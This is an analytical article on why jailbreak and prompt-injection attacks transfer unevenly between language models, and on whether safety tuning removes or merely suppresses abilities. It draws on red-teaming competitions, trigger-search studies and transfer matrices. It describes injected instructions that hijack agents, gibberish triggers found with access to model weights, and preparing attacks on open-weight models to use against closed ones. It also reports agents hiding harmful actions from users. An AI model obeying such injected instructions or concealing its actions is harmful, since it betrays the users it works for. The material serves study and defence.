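# What asymmetric attack transfer reveals about how safety tuning reshapes models

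## How safety tuning works and how its failures are measured

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, and attacks are inputs written to get around that training. Attacks often transfer between models, but unevenly. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran attacks from a public competition. The 44 that had broken Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models, while 0% of those that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5.

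This asymmetry raises the question of whether safety tuning, the training meant to make a model refuse or handle harmful requests safely, removes an ability or suppresses it, leaving the ability intact but the model disposed not to show it. If the ability were removed, regaining it would take about as much training as learning it the first time. The question predates the transfer data. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, listed how fine-tuning changes a pretrained model among the field's open problems, and listed the removal of unknown undesirable capabilities separately.

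As a harmless example, suppose a publisher wants a chatbot that never gives away the ending of a certain detective novel. When asked "Who killed Lord Ashby?", it should reply "I'm sorry, I can't give away the ending" instead of "The gardener". Tuning might suppress the answer while leaving the information in the model, or it might remove the information, so that the model would have to be trained on the novel again to answer.

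### Where refusals enter the training

A language model starts as a huge set of random numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. If that text includes the detective novel, or forum threads about it, learning to predict the text well includes learning who killed Lord Ashby. The result is the base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Asked about Lord Ashby, it may answer or it may add more questions about the book, but it rarely refuses. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, reports a refusal rate near zero for base models.

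Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates these stages well because its developers published the full training process. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then training on 100 billion tokens of selected material, then a stage for long documents. The selected material deliberately includes some instructions with responses. Even an official base model may therefore have been trained on requests and replies, which makes the distinction between base and tuned models less sharp than the terms suggest.

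Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developer collects requests paired with good responses and trains the base model to imitate the responses. For a request x and a response made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, training minimises

−Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token of the response, given the request and the tokens before it. This is the pretraining objective with a narrower target. Refusals enter as ordinary pairs: the publisher drops "Who killed Lord Ashby?" and its apology into a pile of examples about recipes and tax forms. A small share is often enough, about 5% according to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026). For the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, 89,642 of the 2,268,468 prompts (4%) came from safety datasets, and another model, DeepSeek R1, wrote the responses to them. The rest of the pile matters too. Training on refusals alone pushes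 a model toward refusing everything, as *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports, and helpful answers hold that drift in check.

In preference optimization the developer supplies two responses to one request, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method, minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]).

π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training stage, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model is kept close to the frozen copy. Training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. In the publisher's case, y⁺ is the apology and y⁻ is "The gardener".

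Developers differ in where they get the refusals. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares refusals written by people with refusals written by the model itself. The model assigned low probability to the human-written refusals, and training on them made it refuse too much and forget other things. The developers therefore told the fine-tuned model to refuse and used its output as the preferred response. Evidently the model could already refuse when told to, and the training changed when it does so. Olmo 3's developers instead took the preferred response in each pair from a large Qwen 3 model and the rejected one from a tiny Qwen 3 model. Safety datasets supplied 11,881 of the 200,000 prompts, but this pairing method does not guarantee that the rejected response was harmful.

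Many training recipes end with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning covers instruction following, mathematics, code and chat, but has no safety category. Other developers do reward safe behaviour at this stage.

None of these objectives contains a term for what the model knows. The loss falls when "I'm sorry" becomes more probable after the question about Lord Ashby and "The gardener" becomes less probable. A change to the weights could achieve that by erasing the link between Ashby and the gardener, or by leaving the link intact and steering the reply elsewhere. The relative length of the training stages weakly suggests the link remains. Pretraining and its two follow-on stages took about 47 days for the larger Olmo 3 model, while everything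 afterwards took about 9, including repeated trial runs, and safety data made up a few per cent of that later training. But the forgetting in the Index SLM experiment shows that a short stage can damage abilities it wasn't meant to change, so the short duration doesn't rule out erasure.

### Attacks and judges

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack as a transformation that turns a plain request into an altered one meant to get past the refusal. In a direct attack, the attacker develops the transformation on the model under test. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops it on one model (the source) and tries it on another (the target). In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the attacks were instructions hidden in the emails, files and web pages that an AI agent reads while working for a user. The agent resists such an attack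 by ignoring the hidden instruction and continuing with the user's task.

With thousands of responses to read, a program called the judge usually decides whether each attack worked. The crudest judge, keyword matching, counts an attack as a success if the response contains no stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". Suppose an attack on the publisher's chatbot draws the reply "It's a fine novel, and the last chapter surprised many readers." Keyword matching would count this as a success, even though the chatbot gave nothing away. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which some replies to translated requests merely translated the request back, and keyword matching counted them as successes.

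Better judges look at content. Some are classifiers that researchers have trained on responses ranked by people. Others are language models with written scoring instructions, and StrongREJECT is a common set. Under it, the judge marks whether the response refuses (r is 1 or 0) and rates from 1 to 5 how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is. The score is

(1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8.

Any refusal scores 0. The remark about the last chapter might earn s = 1 and c = 3, for a score of 0.25, which is below the 0.5 cut-off that Nguyen and colleagues use. "The gardener, with the pruning knife" could earn full marks, for a score of 1.

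A wrong answer can also score well if the judge doesn't know the facts, because the formula rewards answers for being convincing. A high score is good evidence that the model has stopped refusing, but only a check against the facts can establish that it still has the knowledge. Most safety testing doesn't need that check, but a study of whether tuning removes knowledge does, because a model that has lost the knowledge may make up an answer.

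This gives two rates. The non-refusal rate is the share of attacks that the model does not refuse, whether or not the response is harmful. The attack success rate is the share whose response the judge labels as both not refused and harmful. The two are easy to confuse. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) now reports both, but its first version presented non-refusal rates as attack success rates. Half-answers, such as a hint that the killer worked outdoors, are also hard to classify. Some studies give them their own label, and others assign them to one of the existing labels. For reasons like these, Chouldechova and colleagues regard an attack success rate as an estimate that depends on the set of requests, the number of tries and the judge, and warn against reading it as a fixed property of the model.

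### Why the same attack works only some of the time

A language model produces a reply one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after an attack the chatbot gives "I'm" a probability of 0.9 as the first token of its reply and "The" a probability of 0.1. Nine times in ten, the reply starts with "I'm", the beginning of an apology, and otherwise it starts with "The", after which the most likely next word is "gardener".

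The temperature setting, T, sharpens or flattens these odds. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales. At T = 0.5 the chance of "The" drops from 0.1 to about 0.01, and at T = 2 it rises to 0.25. At T = 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which nearly eliminates the variation. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) reports that labels still changed between runs at temperature 0, and attributes this to noise in the judge and, probably, to rounding differences in the graphics processors.

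Trying each attack only once is a poor measurement, because an attack that usually fails may still succeed if repeated. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of p = 0.01, where 90 tries bring the chance to about 60%. Judging errors accumulate in the same way. A judge that mistakes one harmless reply in a hundred for a harmful one has about a 60% chance of recording at least one false success in 90 harmless replies. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) draw ten responses to every attack and record both the average and the highest judge score, to distinguish attacks that work every time from those that worked once.

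This noise matters particularly in transfer studies, which usually include an attack because it succeeded at least once on its source model, perhaps by luck. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the same models where they had first succeeded, some failed. A failure on the target model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how reliably the attack works on its source model.

### Weights, layers and activations

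If a chatbot gives the right answer for the right reasons, its reply shows that it has the knowledge. But if a thousand attacks fail to draw out the answer, the knowledge may be gone or well guarded, or the attacks may have been bad. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network. It argues that behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present, and that verifying its absence requires examining the mechanism.

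Once training ends, the weights stay the same whatever the user types. Activations are the numbers that the model computes from the weights and a particular input, so they differ with every request. The computation passes through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, and every layer reads the vectors and adds something to them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Writing h for the vectors, the output of layer ℓ is, leaving out some rescaling,

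h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention + MLP.

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "Ashby" can encode that somebody killed him. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token's vector separately and often retrieves facts. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

A vector with thousands of entries is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is a way of moving through that space. Suppose the activations for requests that the chatbot refuses lie further along some direction than those for requests it answers. A researcher can then measure how far along that direction a new request's activations lie, and can push them forward or back to see whether the chatbot starts or stops refusing. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction which steers refusal need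 not be the model's only or complete representation of it.

A circuit is a subset of the model's components, and the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour. The chatbot might have one circuit that retrieves "gardener" and another that recognises a request for spoilers. Suppression would leave the retrieving circuit working.

### What access to a model means

A person's access to a model determines which attacks they can run and which of these measurements they can make. With query access, a person sends text and reads replies through a chat window or a programming interface, and can sometimes control settings such as temperature. With a fine-tuning service, the customer also uploads training examples, the developer trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer queries that copy without seeing the weights. Training that weakens the model's refusals is a fine-tuning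 attack, even if the customer didn't intend it. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude fine-tuning attacks from their framework for prompting, saying that the attacks need a different set-up.

Having a model's weights gives the most access. Someone who has them can read and edit the activations, train the model further on anything, and sample from it as often as their hardware allows, and no company can cut off their access. Open-weight models are those whose weights anyone can download, while closed models stay on the developer's servers. Because attacks can transfer between models, an attacker can prepare one on an open-weight model and then send it to a closed one, as Angell and colleagues point out.

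A few developers release more than the final weights. Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3 with its training data and intermediate versions, including the base model. The base model is the most useful of these for deciding whether safety tuning suppresses a capability or removes it, because it retains what the model could do before it was trained to refuse. Open-weight developers do not always release one. For example, Qwen 3 32B, one of the models that Ettinger and colleagues compare with Olmo 3, has no public base version.

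## What a transfer matrix measures, and why it is asymmetric

Researchers measure attack transfer by taking the attacks that succeeded on each model and running them on all the others. They record the results in a transfer matrix, a table with source models as rows and target models as columns. Each cell gives the transfer rate, the share of attacks successful on the source that also succeed on the target. If researchers fill in the diagonal, it shows the results of rerunning attacks on the model they came from.

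The matrix is asymmetric when the rate from A to B differs from the rate from B to A. The two rates usually differ, and simple arithmetic can explain the difference without invoking safety tuning.

### One pool of inputs for every model

Suppose the publisher has two chatbots, A and B, and tries the same 1,000 prompts on each, all of them attempts to learn who killed Lord Ashby. The failure set of A, written F_A, contains every prompt that succeeds against A, and |F_A| is the number of prompts in it. F_A ∩ F_B contains the prompts that break both chatbots. The two transfer rates are

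T(A→B) = |F_A ∩ F_B| / |F_A|

T(B→A) = |F_A ∩ F_B| / |F_B|.

The numerators are the same, so dividing one rate by the other cancels the overlap:

T(A→B) / T(B→A) = |F_B| / |F_A|.

Suppose chatbot A fails on 50 of 1,000 prompts and chatbot B fails on 400, and their weaknesses are unrelated. B fails on 40% of all the prompts, so by chance it should also fail on about 20 of the 50 that break A. The transfer rate from A to B is then 20/50, or 40%, and the rate from B to A is 20/400, or 5%, an eightfold difference. If all 50 of A's failures also broke B, the rates would be 100% and 12.5%. If only four did, they would be 8% and 1%. The ratio is always eight because the number of shared failures is divided by 50 in one direction and by 400 in the other.

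With a fixed pool, asymmetry means only that one model fails more often than the other, which was already clear from the two failure counts. Whether the models share weaknesses depends on how far the overlap exceeds the 20 expected by chance.

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, ran a real experiment of this kind. They took clones of six websites, including Gmail and LinkedIn, from an existing test environment and paired each of 18 everyday tasks with 35 planted messages, making 630 combinations. They tested AI agents running on six models on every combination and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the planted button or link. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded in 80 of the 630 cases. The table compares it with the other five models; three of the failure counts were calculated from the published transfer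 rates.

| Other model | Attacks that broke it | Transfer from GPT-5 to it | Transfer from it to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 73.8% | 56.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | 90.0% | 56.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 171 | 81.2% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 78.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 88.8% | 26.0% |

The identity holds in every row. For example, 71 attacks broke both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. They make up 88.8% of the 80 attacks that broke GPT-5 and 26.0% of the 273 that broke DeepSeek-R1. The ratio of the two rates is about 3.4, which equals 273 divided by 80.

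Korgul and colleagues conclude that attacks that succeed against more robust models transfer better. On average, attacks that broke GPT-5 transferred at 82.5%, against 39.1% for those that broke DeepSeek-R1. They connect low attack success with stronger alignment, but a model can also fall to few attacks because it is less capable. Llama 4 Maverick fell to only 17% of the attacks, but it completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks when not under attack, compared with 89% for GPT-5. It may often have lost track of the task before clicking anything. The attacks that succeeded against it still transferred at about 70% on average, slightly better than those that broke Claude Sonnet 3.7, which completed 83% of the ordinary tasks. High outgoing transfer is therefore poor evidence that the source model has had good safety tuning.

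So far each input either breaks a model or doesn't. When attacks work only some of the time, the identity survives in a slightly different form. Let p_A(x) be the chance that input x succeeds against A on one try. If researchers try every input in a large pool once on the source and rerun the successes once on the target, the rates they should expect are about

T(A→B) ≈ Σ p_A(x) p_B(x) / Σ p_A(x)

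T(B→A) ≈ Σ p_A(x) p_B(x) / Σ p_B(x),

with the sums running over the pool. The numerators again cancel, leaving the ratio of the two models' average failure rates. The diagonal becomes Σ p_A(x)² / Σ p_A(x), which is below 100% unless every attack that ever works always works. If every attack has an even chance, only half of the successes will repeat. A transfer rate of 40% is then close to the 50% that the same attacks achieve on their own source.

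### When attackers search each model separately

The identity needs a pool that every model faces, and most transfer studies don't have one. Attackers work on A until they have some attacks that break it, do the same for B, and then the researchers swap the two collections. Writing S_A and S_B for the collections, the rates are now

T(A→B) = |S_A ∩ F_B| / |S_A|

T(B→A) = |S_B ∩ F_A| / |S_B|.

The numerators count different attacks, so nothing cancels and the ratio can take any value.

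Suppose the publisher's two chatbots each fail on 100 of the 1,000 prompts, and 50 of those prompts break both, so the fixed-pool rates are 50% in each direction. A team looking for attacks on A submits ten prompts, all from the shared 50. Another team, working on B, finds a quirk that only B has and submits ten variations on it. The matrix will show 100% transfer from A to B and 0% from B to A, although the two chatbots are equally robust.

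Differences like this can arise systematically because attackers tend to stop searching once they succeed. Crude attacks are enough to break a weak model, so its row consists mostly of those, even though more effective attacks would have broken it too. Crude attacks fail against a strong model, so only the more effective ones are collected for its row.

Researchers saw asymmetric transfer in image classifiers years before they looked for it in language models. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) made tiny changes to photographs to fool each of 18 classifiers, then tested the altered images across all 306 ordered pairs of models. Images that fooled VGG 16 usually fooled Inception-v2 too, but the reverse was much less common. The two VGG networks were the best sources even though AlexNet resisted attack best, so robustness did not explain the asymmetry.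 Su and colleagues attributed the VGG networks' success to their simple design, which later networks had built on. The transfer rates also include attacks that failed on the source, so a source could score poorly just because it was hard to attack.

In a later experiment on image models, the source's robustness did affect how well attacks transferred, but more robustness did not always help. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, compared versions of one classifier hardened to different degrees by training against altered images. With an ordinary source, 40.0% of attacks pushed VGG 16 into a chosen wrong answer. A slightly hardened source raised this to 78.8%, but a more strongly hardened one reached only 62.4%. Springer and colleagues suspect that a very robust classifier ignores the fragile patterns that ordinary classifiers rely on, so attacks on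 it leave those patterns alone. The best amount of hardening also depended on the target. The more strongly hardened source did better against CLIP, a model trained on images and captions.

### The Gray Swan competition

The largest transfer matrix for language-model agents comes from a competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Gray Swan, a security company, ran it with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and several developers. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use software tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Unlike most real attackers, contestants could see the whole conversation before the agent's turn and knew exactly which harmful action they had to produce.

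In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user hid that action. A program checked the first condition, and a language model judged the second. By this measure, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gray Swan then selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. The researchers ran each attack once on all 13 models and two others, except that they left out the computer-use attacks for models that can't read images. The attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Opus, even counting those that had come from Opus itself, and 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL 235B. Success rates vary just as sharply between the rows of the matrix, which group the attacks by the model they came from.

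| Source model | Attacks rerun | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (rerun on its source) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | above 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 109, 163 and 182 | 1–5% | above 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Against most targets, attacks from robust sources succeeded more often than attacks from weak ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan competition in which transfer also varied with both the source and the target. Attacks that had broken o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet transferred best, and o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B were among the easiest targets.

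Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry arises because an attack that beats strong safety training must exploit some basic weakness that most models share in how they follow instructions, whereas attacks on vulnerable models can use simpler tricks that stronger models resist. As evidence, they point to families of nearly identical attacks that work widely, the largest of which has 63 attacks and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

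CAISI, the US testing body, reports in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attacks on more robust models were likely to transfer to less robust ones, "but not the other way around". This is slightly too strong, since 1–5% of the attacks from GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 did work on Opus. Dziemian (2026) writes in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that anyone who breaks the most robust model will probably break them all. This is right for someone who has all 44 attacks, but a single attack had between a 44% and 81% chance of working on a given model.

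### How well the explanation holds up

The small sample of 44 attacks can't explain the gap. Allowing for ordinary sampling error, a measured rate of 44% suggests a true rate between about 30% and 59%. When none of 276 tries succeed, the true rate is unlikely to be much above 1%. The real uncertainty is larger because the attacks are not independent. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so one person's favourite method may appear many times.

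The choice of scenarios is a bigger problem. Opus fell in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that count towards the published success rates. With at most nine attacks per scenario, Qwen's 276 attacks must come from at least 31. Opus's row therefore comes largely from scenarios where even the strongest model could fail, and these may be easy to attack on every model. Qwen's row includes many scenarios where nobody broke Opus. This difference in scenarios, rather than attack quality, could explain some of the asymmetry. Comparing the two rows on only the scenarios where Opus fell would show how much.

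Contestants could also see what succeeded on one model and adapt it for the next, which Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge may inflate the transfer rates. An attack that somebody had already used on five weaker models before trying it on Opus would naturally work on those five when Gray Swan reran it. So the 44–81% is probably too high as an estimate for attacks developed on Opus alone. Reuse can't explain the 0%, though, since it should raise transfer to Opus as well. Reuse also weakens the evidence from the families of similar attacks, because a single contestant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest family.

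The successes against Opus, about 60 in 12,000 attempts (0.5%), were probably not just luck. If every attempt had simply had a 0.5% chance of working, hardly any of the successful attacks would have worked a second time. But at least half of the attacks on the Claude and GPT models succeeded again on their source model, about the same share as for Qwen and other weak models. Most of the attacks in both rows were therefore fairly reliable on their source model, so unreliability doesn't explain why Qwen's attacks failed on Opus. The individual cells are still noisy, because each attack ran only once per model.

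Attacks can even succeed more often on the target than on the source. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, found this on average for several attack methods and suggests that it happens when the source is more capable or has better safety tuning than the target. The survey used different sets of models as sources and targets, so it never measured the same pair in both directions. But the finding fits the idea that what an attack has to overcome on the target matters as much as its source.

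The matrix itself contains evidence that the 0% depends on how people searched. At least 44% of the Opus attacks also worked on Qwen, so some attacks that break Qwen also break Opus. The people attacking Qwen didn't submit them, or Gray Swan's sample missed them, probably because easier attacks were plentiful. The asymmetry therefore doesn't require two kinds of vulnerability. All the attacks might exploit the same weakness and differ only in strength, and a search against a strong model would still collect the stronger ones.

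Nobody varied safety training while holding the rest of the model fixed. There is some reason to think that safety training matters more than general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 have similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Across all the models, the correlation between test score and attack success was weak and not statistically significant. But models from different companies differ in their data, size and design as well as their safety training. Even if robustness depends on the training recipe, the matrix can't show which part is responsible.

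The kind of attack is the most serious limit on what these results can show about whether safety tuning suppresses an ability or removes it. The attacks were hidden instructions to an agent, not harmful questions that the model should refuse. In one scenario, the harmful action was marking an important email as read. Developers want an email assistant to be able to do that when its user asks, so Opus's resistance isn't evidence that the ability is gone. To resist, Opus had to recognise that the request didn't come from its user.

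An attack counts as a success only if the model takes the harmful action and the attempt also passes the remaining checks, mainly concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those passed the remaining checks. For Opus, about 24% passed, which, given its overall success rate, implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini's rate was therefore about eight times Opus's for the harmful action and seventeen times for full success. When an attack from Qwen fails on Opus, Opus may have ignored it, or obeyed it and then told the user.

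Newer models have lower rates, but large gaps between developers remain. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures from a July benchmark of injected instructions. With one attempt, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT 5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0% and 20.0%. If each attempt against GPT 5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, the rate within 15 attempts would be about 38%. The observed 20.0% suggests that successes are concentrated in certain attacks or scenarios, which is when the choice of attacks for a transfer matrix matters most.

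### When a program finds the attacks

The closest evidence on refusals of harmful questions comes from *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025). A trigger is a string of tokens, usually gibberish, that makes a model more likely to answer a harmful request when added to that request. A program finds triggers by searching with access to a model's weights. Earlier work had suggested that triggers transfer widely between models. Meade and colleagues tested this on 13 open models, six of which had safety training by preference optimization or a related form of reinforcement learning.

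Some models answer harmful requests without any trigger, so the researchers measured the change that the trigger makes:

ΔASR = ASR with the trigger − ASR without it,

counting negative values as zero. ASR is the attack success rate, here the share of 25 harmful requests that a model answers harmfully according to an automatic judge, Llama Guard. Unlike a transfer rate, this measure also includes requests on which the trigger failed against its source.

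Triggers that the program found on Vicuna and Guanaco models, which had no preference-based safety training, worked on a few similar models, but the average change on all six preference-optimized models was close to zero. This resembles the competition, where attacks on weak models failed against strong ones. But triggers from the robust models also failed on most other models, and did not transfer even between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

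This is partly because the searches on robust models often failed outright. Triggers for the larger Llama 2 raised the rate of harmful answers on that model by only four percentage points on average, so there was little success to carry over. The competition, by contrast, reran only attacks that had worked. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) removes this difference for one source, a small Qwen3 model, by keeping only tasks where the search had succeeded. Triggers made for one task succeeded 61.3% of the time on the source and 24.7% on a larger Qwen3 model. Triggers made to work on many tasks succeeded 47.5% of the time on the source and 36.0% on the larger model. Both kinds of trigger succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

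Even a successful trigger, then, tends to stay within its model family. A plausible reason is that people write their attacks in language that every model can process, while the program fits its string to the numbers inside one network. Angell and colleagues found that transfer depends on how strongly an attack works on the source and how similarly the two models represent text internally. If that similarity is the same in both directions, it can't by itself make transfer asymmetric, so the asymmetry has to come from the strength of the attacks or the resistance of the target. To test the role of similarity, Angell and colleagues trained a source model on the target's answers to harmless requests. Attacks on the retrained source transferred better, even though the training data included none of the target's refusals of harmful requests.

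Meade and colleagues also compared ways of teaching refusal. They looked at models that had learned to refuse only by supervised fine-tuning, including one they trained on Llama 2 Chat's responses. Without triggers, these models could look very safe. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024), the preprint of the same study, gives the share of harmful answers averaged over five sets of requests.

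| Model | How it learned to refuse | Harmful answers without a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | preference optimization | 0.0% |
| Starling 7B β | preference optimization | 1.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, imitating Llama 2 Chat | fine-tuning | 0.2% |
| Saferpaca 7B | fine-tuning | 2.1% |
| SelfAlign 7B | fine-tuning | 4.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | fine-tuning | 12.0% |
| Koala 7B | fine-tuning | 20.4% |

After 100 steps of the search, triggers had made no difference to Llama 2 7B Chat or Starling, but they had raised the rate of harmful answers from the fine-tuned models by at least 40 percentage points. One of these fine-tuned models, the imitation of Llama 2 Chat, had copied the original's refusals almost perfectly but acquired little of its resistance to attack. Triggers for the fine-tuned models also worked on requests not used in the search, including some on quite different subjects. Llama Guard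 doesn't check whether an answer is correct, so these results show only that the models failed to refuse.

In the study's one controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model twice on the same data, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by DPO, a preference optimization method. Attacks broke the two versions about equally fast and to about the same extent, so the comparison doesn't support crediting preference optimization itself for the robustness of Llama 2 and Gemma. The researchers suspect that the model was too small, or the data too limited, for DPO to work properly. Those two models had also gone through extensive red-teaming, in which people search for attacks so that the developer can train against them, and that may have done more for their robustness than the choice of training objective.

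## Whether one model's failures lie inside another's

One model's failures are nested inside another's when every prompt that breaks the stronger model also breaks the weaker one. Nesting depends on which prompts cause the failures, whereas asymmetric transfer can come from the number of failures alone. The asymmetry in the Gray Swan competition therefore suggests, but does not establish, that a small set of failures lies inside a large one. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked widely, while attacks that had broken Qwen never worked on Opus.

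In the publisher's pool of 1,000 prompts, where chatbot A failed on 50 and chatbot B on 400, the two transfer rates differ eightfold whether the failure sets are nested or unrelated. What distinguishes the two cases is how far the overlap exceeds chance:

overlap ÷ chance = |F_A ∩ F_B| × N / (|F_A| × |F_B|),

where N is the number of prompts in the pool. Unrelated weaknesses give 1. Nesting gives 50 × 1,000 / (50 × 400), or 2.5, which is the most this pair of chatbots could reach. If B had failed on only 100 prompts, nesting would have given 10, so the figure is hard to compare between pairs of models. A second measure, which psychologists call Loevinger's H and use to check whether test questions form a scale from easy to hard, avoids this problem:

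H = (shared failures − shared failures expected by chance) / (smaller failure set − shared failures expected by chance).

H is 0 at chance and 1 for nested sets. If B also failed in 35 of the 50 cases where A failed, H would be (35 − 20) / (50 − 20), or 0.5.

This calculation works for Korgul and colleagues' test of web agents because every agent faced the same 630 combinations of task and planted message. Of the 80 attacks that broke GPT-5, 71 also broke DeepSeek-R1, about twice the 35 expected by chance, which gives an H of 0.80. Across the five comparisons with GPT-5, H runs from 0.69 to 0.87, so GPT-5's failures lie mostly, but not entirely, inside those of each weaker agent. Chance may explain some of the exceptions. The calculation doesn't work for the competition's matrix because each row contains different attacks.

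### One ladder or several weaknesses

The simplest explanation for nested failure sets would be that attacks differ only in strength and models only in resistance, and an attack succeeds whenever its strength exceeds the model's resistance. For any two models, every attack that succeeds against the more resistant one would then also succeed against the other, so the more resistant model's failures would lie inside the other's.

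Several independent weaknesses don't by themselves produce nested failures. Suppose chatbot A reveals a novel's ending to anyone who asks in Welsh, and chatbot B reveals it to anyone who claims to be the novel's editor. Neither failure set lies inside the other, even if B fails far more often. Nesting can still arise if one model is at least as resistant as the other to every kind of attack, so finding it in a single pair doesn't establish that there is only one scale of attack strength. Models that fail equally often provide a stricter test, because failure sets of the same size can be nested only if they are identical.

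*Manifold of Failure* (2026) provides some evidence that models don't form a single ranking in which each one's failures lie inside the next one's. The study mapped behaviour onto a grid of 625 cells and recorded which cells a search reached for each of five models. It compared each pair of models by Jaccard similarity, the number of cells reached for both models divided by the number reached for either. The values ranged from 0.48 to 0.69, and Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 were the most alike.

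A middling Jaccard value doesn't by itself rule out nesting. The publisher's two chatbots would score only 50/400, or 0.125, even if their failures were perfectly nested. But when three sets are nested, the similarity between the smallest and the largest equals the product of the two steps between them. The two highest values in the study are 0.69 and 0.56, so that product could be at most 0.39, and every pair scores higher. So no three of the five models can have nested sets. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the search ran on each model separately, so a cell missing from one model's set may be a failure the search didn't find.

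### Identical safety training on different base models

Models from different companies differ in too many ways for their failures to reveal much about safety tuning. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) kept the safety tuning the same and varied the pretraining. They started from 75 public base models with a billion parameters each, three pretrained on each of 25 datasets. The three models for each dataset differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the text.

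Each base model then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. The researchers sampled 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 attack prompts and used an automatic judge, WildGuard, to calculate a non-refusal rate for each prompt.

They measured agreement between two models by correlating these rates across the prompts. With only 20 responses per prompt, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly, so they divided the raw correlation r by the models' reliabilities:

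corrected r = r / √(ρ_A ρ_B).

Here ρ_A is an estimate of how closely A's rates would match a fresh set of A's own rates, based on comparing one half of its responses with the other.

| What the two models share | Agreement | Agreement beyond template and request | Reliable failures that carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.946 | 75.0% |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 0.421 | 60.9% |
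| Neither | 0.779 | 0.365 | 58.7% |

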